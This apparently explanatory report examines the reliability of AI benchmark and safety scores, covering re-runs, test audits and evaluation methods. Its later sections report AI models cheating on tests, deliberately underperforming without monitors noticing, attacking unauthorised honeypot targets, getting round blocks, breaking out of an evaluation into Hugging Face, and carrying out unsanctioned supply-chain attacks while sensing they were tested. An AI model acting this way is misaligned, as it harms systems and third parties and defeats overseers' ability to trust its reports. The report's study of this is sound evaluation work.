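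Even one sentence in the prompt can change a model's score. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, used a short prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower. An outsider who hadn't read Z.ai's instructions might have accused the company of inflating its results.

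Careful testers guard against this by first trying to reproduce a score the developer has published. CAISI did so with GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026, before relying on its other results for GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did the same with a harder programming test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's numbers for GPT-5.4 by running the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. CAIS had found and fixed several faults in the testing software during its first large runs.

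Checking a re-run against the developer's published score is sensible, but it makes agreement between developers and outsiders somewhat less impressive. A tester whose score comes out five points low will look for a bug, and will probably stop looking once the scores match. Some of the agreement therefore comes from testers using the developer's score as a target, and they might have corrected fewer of their own errors if the published score had been lower.

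Re-runs can also come out higher. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the outside test of command-line work, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and Artificial Analysis measured 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a run of 66 tasks with three attempts at each, so the 2.1-point difference is less than one and a half tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, because with 198 attempts at a pass rate of 60%, luck in the attempts alone gives a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

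OpenAI published its best score from any effort setting, and the outside evaluator's score was still higher. Astra's reported gain over Sol on this test is nearly as large as its gain on database migration. The outside result makes it more believable that Astra improved a great deal at long programming jobs, but it is not evidence of whether the migration tasks are any good.

### When outsiders got a different model

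Outsiders can't check a developer's score by re-running the test if the developer tested one model and released another. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick. The version it tested on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was different from the one people could download. Meta's announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on thezvi, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

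Meta had disclosed that the ranked model was "experimental", but many users assumed the ranking applied to the model they were getting. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the public version to the site. Later that week, TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked below much older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

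Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times as he left the company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his admission that the results were "fudged a little bit". By his account, the team raised its scores by not running every benchmark on the same model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an unhappy departure to start his own company, so he had little reason to soften his criticism. But his admission embarrassed his own employer, and LMArena's evidence already suggested the same thing.

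If LeCun is right, each published score could have been accurate for some model, but publishing them together misleadingly implied that they all came from one model. Epoch could hardly have detected this by comparing scores on GPQA Diamond. Maverick's gap of 2.8 points was the largest of the eight, but only one standard error.

An older case, OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics test FrontierMath, had a similar cause. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of over 25%. Epoch AI had built the test with secret funding from OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could use and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's staff said that they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Nobody showed that the first score was false, but OpenAI got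 it with a model that customers couldn't buy.

Customers who read the migration score also can't tell whether it applies to the Astra on sale, because OpenAI may have tested Astra in its research environment rather than through its API. Re-running the test through the API would settle this, but only OpenAI has the tasks.

### US government re-tests of two Chinese models

CAISI re-runs developers' tests and also uses its own, including some that no developer can see. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results made it look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, but found the model closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old, on its full set of tests.

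CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, using CAISI's own measurements of both.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| Three mathematics tests, averaged | Yes | 96% | 94% |
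| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek matches Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics but is 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with non-public tasks. It is also 14 points behind on the hacking test, whose tasks are public (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of them), which is evidence against the explanation that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. DeepSeek may be weaker at puzzles and long jobs with tools than at exam questions. Whatever the reason, its GPQA score was accurate but a poor guide to those other abilities.

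PortBench is the closest of these tests to a database migration. A model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI scores the result by the share of hidden checks it passes. CAISI used PortBench again for GLM-5.2. In June 2026, the model's developer had claimed that it was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding when it came out, but the PortBench results gave much less support to the comparison with Anthropic's models. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points), while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points) and the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

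CAISI gave all the models the same general-purpose harness and budget, and GLM-5.2 might do better in a harness that suits it. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for similar reasons. CAISI is also part of a government with an interest in the race between American and Chinese companies. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI finds a widening gap between the two countries' models, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one.

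PortBench is also closed, so readers have to trust CAISI's results much as they have to trust OpenAI's on the migration tasks. But CAISI doesn't sell a model, and none of the developers it compared could use the tasks to prepare their models.

### Epic's sepsis model

Outsiders have occasionally managed to check a company's own figure for a closed product. The best-known case involves Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals. The software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and evaluated the model itself, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

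Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's advantage over guessing was therefore half what Epic's lowest figure implied and about 40% of what its highest implied.

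At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as Epic expected customers to do. That may explain part of the gap, but a hospital reading Epic's figure could not have known how much of the performance depended on tuning.

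In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. It also made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics. Those orders had made the old model look more useful than it was, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, and a later warning adds little.

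The researchers could test Epic's product independently, without Epic's data, because Michigan had the product and its own patient records. A company that has migrated many databases could similarly test Astra by giving it old projects whose correct results the company already knows.

### Why re-runs may understate the error in closed tests

Except for Epic's, these developer-run scores come from tests that outsiders could repeat or at least try to repeat, and developers know this when they publish. A company that added five points to its GPQA Diamond score would be taking a serious risk for a small reward, since Epoch, CAISI or a graduate student could expose it within days. The one-point average gap on that test may therefore be a poor estimate of how developers behave when they can't be caught.

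Honest mistakes also go unnoticed for longer on closed tests. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later changes with the solutions, and that the model had looked them up. Xeophon discovered this soon after the release, but the score had already attracted plenty of attention. A migration test built from real projects could have the same fault.

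Closed tests could be more accurate in some respects. Few people will read the migration row, so OpenAI gains less from inflating it than from inflating a famous benchmark. If the tasks really are private, a rival's model also can't have learned the answers from the internet.

Even a successful re-run doesn't fully settle how far to trust a score. If every model had memorised the questions, Epoch's results would still match the developers', because the models would answer from memory in both sets of runs. A re-run reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, but CAISI needed different tests to find that the model was months behind the rivals DeepSeek had compared it with.

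Only in Epic's case did outsiders check a figure that the company had measured on data nobody else had, and that was also the case here in which the product itself fell furthest short. Applying that shortfall to OpenAI would be rash, because Epic's case became famous for its bad result, and hospitals differ from one another in ways that databases may not. To estimate the usual error in closed AI tests, outsiders would need to run a good number of them, chosen before anyone knew the results, and developers would have to let them.

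## What outside inspection of test sets has found

Re-running a test can't reveal mistakes in the test itself, because a grader that rejects correct answers for OpenAI will also reject them for Epoch AI. Someone has to read the tasks to find such mistakes. Audits of three well-known tests found faults in a sixth to two-fifths of the tasks. Not all the auditors were outsiders, since OpenAI and Epoch had each put together one of the tests.

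### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem starts from a bug report or feature request that a project's programmers have already dealt with. The model gets the report or request and the old code, and has to make the change. The grader runs tests that the model can't see, some to check the requested change and others to check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified by having software engineers review 1,699 candidates, three engineers to each, and remove the faulty ones.

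OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One problem's tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description didn't specify. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

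The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. Unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such problems. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500, since this audit didn't cover the other 362. Any faults in those are probably tests so lenient that they pass incomplete fixes, which an audit of frequently failed problems would tend to miss.

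### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way, and withdrew the advice about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, and only those got a thorough review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30% broken.

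Many of the faults were familiar ones that make scores too low: tests that were too strict, and descriptions that left out requirements or misled the model. But some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass, which makes scores too high. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If OpenAI's counts are right, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 7 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests and memorised solutions could each explain some of those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying existing solutions.

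An outsider had warned about SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The post describes an audit of 100 tasks, done at least partly with Claude. The author picked the tasks at random, which is a better way to find lenient tests than starting from failures, and found many whose tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. In one task, passing the tests required reproducing a mistake that the project's programmers later fixed. A commenter who had audited the whole set considered 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

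These independent findings matter because a company whose models fail a task has an interest in blaming the task. OpenAI's audits are also hard to check because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI keeps nearly all the FrontierMath problems private. Expert mathematicians write them and other mathematicians review them. After a second review of a random subsample, Epoch estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error.

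That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a new version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

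Epoch didn't sort these errors by kind in its change log. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new version changed both the problem statements and the answer-checking procedures. Part of the jump from 5% to 42% may come from a broader definition of an error.

The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's results on the news aggregator backlist. The faults had mostly lowered the models' scores, by roughly equal amounts.

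### How many migration tasks might be faulty

Without other information about OpenAI's migration test, a reader could start by guessing that between a sixth and two-fifths of its tasks are faulty. That guess may be too pessimistic, because people tend to audit a test when its results look odd, and an audit that finds nothing wrong gets little attention. Both SWE-bench tests also reuse code and tests that programmers wrote for other purposes, whereas OpenAI can afford to commission migration tasks and have specialists check them. It has good reason to do so if it uses the results to develop its models.

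Money and expertise haven't kept other test sets free of faults, though. Experts wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the test, and it had the highest share of faults of the three, although problems that take a mathematician days are also hard to check. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified through a careful clean-up, and it still had faults. No outsiders read the migration test, so none can post a warning about it the next day.

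A faulty task that every model fails does limited harm to a comparison between models. If a fifth of the migration tasks were impossible, Astra would have passed 79.9% of the rest and Claude Fable 5.1 72.3%, a lead of 7.6 points instead of the published 6.1.

Faults that affect one company's models more than another's are worse, and ordinary maintenance can produce them. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit from those its own model failed. If it maintained the migration test in the same way, its staff would fix graders that wrongly rejected GPT's answers. They would be less likely to notice a grader that wrongly rejected only Claude's, perhaps because Claude tends to arrange the tables in a different but equally valid way. The test would gradually favour OpenAI's models without anyone intending it.

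### What transcripts add

An inspector can read the tasks to check whether a correct answer would pass, but needs the transcripts, which record each step the model took, to see how the model passed or failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study, found refusals and faulty tools this way, both of which can look like a lack of ability in a table of scores.

Transcripts can also show that a model passed by exploiting a flaw in the grader or breaking the rules of the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It was measuring Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time.

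When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The same runs therefore gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was scored, and launch tables don't show that scoring rule.

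OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, which is believable because the post is unflattering to OpenAI.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the rest of the range: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

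These figures are rough. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and its interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. It also defines cheating broadly enough to include bad behaviour that wouldn't necessarily raise a test score, such as freeing up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

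Other testers have found much less cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its own logs from ordinary benchmarks and found that cheating had produced a passing solution in at least 0.3% of runs on a computer-hacking test and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Those figures are minimums from older models, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which measured cheating in 21 text games, likewise found that a model's rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. Gray Swan's list therefore doesn't show how often a model would cheat on database migrations.

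### How unequal cheating can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer gives two models an internal test of 100 tasks. Without cheating, Model A would pass 60 and Model B 55. Model A cheats in 1% of its runs and Model B in 20%. Cheating always works, and each model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have passed without cheating. The developer can score the runs in the three ways that METR tried.

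| How the developer scores cheating | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As success | 60.4% | 64.0% | B leads by 3.6 points |
| As failure | 59.4% | 44.0% | A leads by 15.4 points |
| It leaves those runs out | 60.0% | 55.0% | A leads by 5.0 points |

If the developer never reads the transcripts, it will publish the first row and rank the weaker model higher. NIST likewise says this is unfair, because loopholes in effect penalise models that stick to the intent of the instructions. Scoring cheating as failure ranks the models correctly but triples the gap between them, because Model B loses credit for tasks it could have done honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs gives the true gap here only because the cheating is spread evenly, which it wasn't in METR's test of Sol.

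The scoring rule alone probably doesn't explain Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in the migration row. If both models cheated as rarely as their successors did in Gray Swan's test, and the cheating always worked, counting it as a success rather than a failure would change the 6.1-point lead by 3.3 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no migration score, so its high cheating rate can't have distorted the row.

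Sol's score is harder to interpret, given what METR found, because OpenAI hasn't said whether it counted cheating as success or failure. If Sol cheated often on the migration tasks and OpenAI counted that as success, Sol's 42.7% is too high and Astra's improvement is larger than it looks. If OpenAI counted it as failure, some of the 21.2-point gain may come from Astra cheating less rather than doing better database work.

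### The case for keeping tasks secret

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also contains the best argument for closed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned in training roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so the audit doesn't show how many points this contamination added to scores.

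Older evidence suggests that it can be worth a lot. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two earlier coding tests, where models did far better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. (Some of that could be because common kinds of task are easier.)

Database migrations are especially hard to test in public. A public test would probably have to use open-source projects that have already changed databases, and their finished migrations would be online for any model to learn from. Companies' own migrations would be more realistic, but they involve customers' records and private code that no sensible company would let OpenAI publish. OpenAI's closed test could well be a better measure of the work customers pay for than any public test.

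However, secrecy doesn't protect the test from its owner. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI partly remedies this by holding some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that OpenAI's access helped. No outsider holds back tasks from the migration test to allow a similar comparison.

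The contamination argument also justifies secrecy only for the tasks. Training data that included the number of tasks, the type of project they came from, the time limit or the rule for scoring cheating would not enable a model to pass a migration. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to avoid contamination but publishes the method behind each test. Epoch has released only 12 FrontierMath problems, but anyone can read the instructions it gives the models, the limits on their output and the code that runs the test.

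OpenAI has good reason to keep the migration grader's code private, because the code might contain the expected results or show a model where the checks are weak. OpenAI could still say whether a program, a model or a person does the grading. Confidentiality justifies leaving out customers' names, but not the number of projects.

OpenAI may have commercial reasons for saying less, such as not wanting rivals to copy its harness, but withholding details for those reasons protects its business, not the accuracy of the score. The migration row also isn't the first score OpenAI has published with little explanation. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it advertised a score of 73.1% on a coding test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and disclosed nothing about what was in the test or how anyone had checked it.

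## Internal scores that support safety claims

If OpenAI's migration score is too high, some customers will choose the wrong model and find out when a migration goes badly. Mistakes in safety scores can do more damage, because developers use them to decide whether to release a model, and the people harmed may never have used it. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

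### When a low score suits the developer

A developer wants its model to score well on good behaviour, so those scores may be inflated for the same reasons as the migration score. It may prefer a low score for dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, even if only OpenAI's own staff use it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. It paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules, which it would not have had to do if Astra had scored lower.

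Developers can also easily get a low score by accident. They have good reason to fix a weak harness that makes a model look bad at coding, but less reason to investigate one that makes it look bad at hacking, because the low score makes the model seem safer. AISI, the UK institute that tested Astra, has found that raising the limit on computation changes how capable AI agents appear. On OpenAI's internal exploit test, a turn limit cut Sol's score by about half. The model could also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on a test, can do so without its monitors detecting it.

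OpenAI also has some reason to want high hacking scores, since it sells Astra partly to people who defend computer systems. It advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built the 20-task internal test from newer ones. Astra scored lower on this closed test, at 39.0%.

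### OpenAI's alignment results

An aligned model does what its users and developer intend and stays within the limits they set. The scores OpenAI published on the launch page are failure rates, so lower is better.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking test | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Circumventing a restriction | 0.00% | 0.29% |
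| Hallucination (misleading claims about its own abilities) | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Unsafe outcomes when using a computer | 2.4% | 22.0% |

For the first row, OpenAI set up a honeypot: it took the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second copy of each answer in a part of the test system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. Astra never attacked that part, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

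OpenAI's system card gives somewhat different figures for Sol. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Another test measured what a model does after a second AI model blocks one of its actions. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and exploited a gap in the blocking system in 0.3%. The launch table's 0.29% seems to count only those exploits. In both tests, the launch page's figures make Sol look better than the card's do, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have picked them to make Astra look better by comparison.

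The note that scores are "the maximum at any effort" is confusing for failure rates. If OpenAI means the best result, each row shows the model at the effort setting where it behaved best. Someone assessing safety needs the worst rate at any setting a customer can choose.

The launch table omits one of the card's less flattering results for Astra. When a model met a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a large improvement, but 19% would look bad next to the two zeros in the table.

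Astra's advantage also shrinks when the models have the protections that customers get. In simulated workplaces, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI gave both models its default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 3.0% and 8.0%.

### How much a zero can rule out

A finding of no misbehaviour means little without the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

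After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (statisticians call this the rule of three). After 50 clean runs, the rate could be as high as about 6%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%.

The launch table doesn't include the number of runs, but another reported figure implies a minimum. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of honeypot test runs. Even one such run would round to 0.2% only if there were more than 400 runs, so Astra's true rate of attacking the honeypot under those conditions is probably below about 0.75%. The gap between that and Sol's 48.2% is too large to be due to chance.

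The circumvention row is much weaker evidence. Sol's 0.29% could be a single failure in about 345 runs. If it is, and Astra had the same number of runs, the models differ by only one failure. Despite its score of zero, Astra could then have a true rate as high as 0.87%, three times the rate OpenAI measured for Sol.

If both models had the same number of runs and Astra had no failures, Sol would need at least six for the difference to pass the usual 95% threshold. At a failure rate of 0.29%, six failures would take about 2,070 runs of each model. The card's broader count is more convincing, because a 5% rate would mean about 17 failures to none even with 345 runs.

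### What OpenAI changed in the system card

A developer can also get a zero by training the model on the test, or on something very similar. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card's alignment chapter to clarify how its tests related to Astra's training. OpenAI states that it built two of the tests, on blocked actions and access warnings, after training finished, so Astra can't have trained on them.

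The honeypot test is a less clear case. OpenAI developed it after the Hugging Face incident and says it didn't build honeypot training tasks to target the test or reproduce the incident. Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, which is sensible, and the test measures whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar situation. But while OpenAI says it built the other two tests after training, it doesn't say whether it did so for this one.

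OpenAI also added warnings that an absence of failures doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and that the honeypot result covers only two planted services during unusually hard problems. It would have been better to have these important qualifications on launch day, when OpenAI put the zero near the top of its announcement.

On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model therefore has to check that both scores come from the same version of each test.

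### AISI's test reversed the order

AISI ran its own test of Astra before the model's release, and Astra did worse than Sol. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. All the attacks took place in a simulation and were outside the scope of the task. AISI also reports, in its own summary of 28 September, that Astra makes such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

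AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes 90 scenarios, each run five times at maximum effort with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Other AI models simulated the environment, and the lead model, usually Claude Opus 5, could rewind a run and try a different approach. The rates therefore come from a search for bad behaviour and don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

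The five runs of a scenario may resemble one another, which would make the 450 runs less informative than 450 independent results. But even if all five always ended the same way, leaving only 90 independent results for each model, the gap of 22.9 points would be about four standard errors, too large to plausibly be luck.

OpenAI's system card gives a different figure for AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). These can't be the runs behind the 29.2% figure, which covered 90 scenarios five times each, for a total of 450. They may come from a separate set of scenarios that AISI wrote by hand. That set left out compaction summaries, which had played a part in an earlier incident at AISI. If so, the 12.0% and 29.2% figures come from two versions of the test, and neither is a correction of the other.

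The instructions for those 499 runs didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. Changing the instructions therefore cut the rate by a factor of 30.

### Why both results can be right

OpenAI's honeypot was inside the test system. In AISI's scenarios, the model appeared to have internet access by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. A model that left the honeypot alone could easily still misuse the internet access.

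Each organisation had also built its test around an accident it knew well. OpenAI based its test on its own agents' breach of Hugging Face. AISI drew on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, and one of its own incidents involved an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Developers are likely to look hardest for failures they have already had, so an outsider with different experience can find problems that a competent, honest internal team would miss.

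The two tests also measure different mixtures of willingness and skill. AISI's headline rate counts completed attacks. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so it would complete more attacks even if both models were equally willing to try. This difference in skill may explain some of the reversal, though Astra's attacks would be no less harmful for it.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated that as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A reader can't tell from the attack rate alone whether this was more careful than Sol's behaviour or a more elaborate way of ignoring the rules.

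Astra may also have detected that it was in a test. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the environment as simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real systems. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI wrote the card, and pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting out of scope.

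The same doubt applies to OpenAI's result of zero. On the honeypot test, OpenAI found a lot of reasoning about how the test worked. In Astra's case, this was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. OpenAI writes that evaluations with this kind of reasoning can be treated much like contaminated ones.

So the honeypot result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on similar problems, but poor evidence of how Astra would behave under different temptations. The rule of three doesn't help here, because it assumes that future situations resemble the tested ones.

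### Outside tests that agreed with OpenAI

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate with that explanation is at most about 0.015%. The observed rate without it was about eleven times that limit. The zero is precise because there were so many runs, but it applies only to that prompt.

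Apollo's comparison also supports OpenAI's claim that Astra improved, since Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, supports the claim too. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI's alignment scores therefore have some value, despite AISI's result.

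Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates. It had only three days to test, and in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. Evaluators placed inside the company could have more time, but they would face the same problem of Astra recognizing evaluations.

This problem seems to be growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises more of the tests.

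### OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's broadest internal test is closer to ordinary work, and OpenAI discloses its size. The company took 54,218 tasks that staff had given its coding agent, Codex, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra and Sol produce the final turn. An automated monitor then rated how badly each model behaved. It flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%). The difference is nearly four standard errors.

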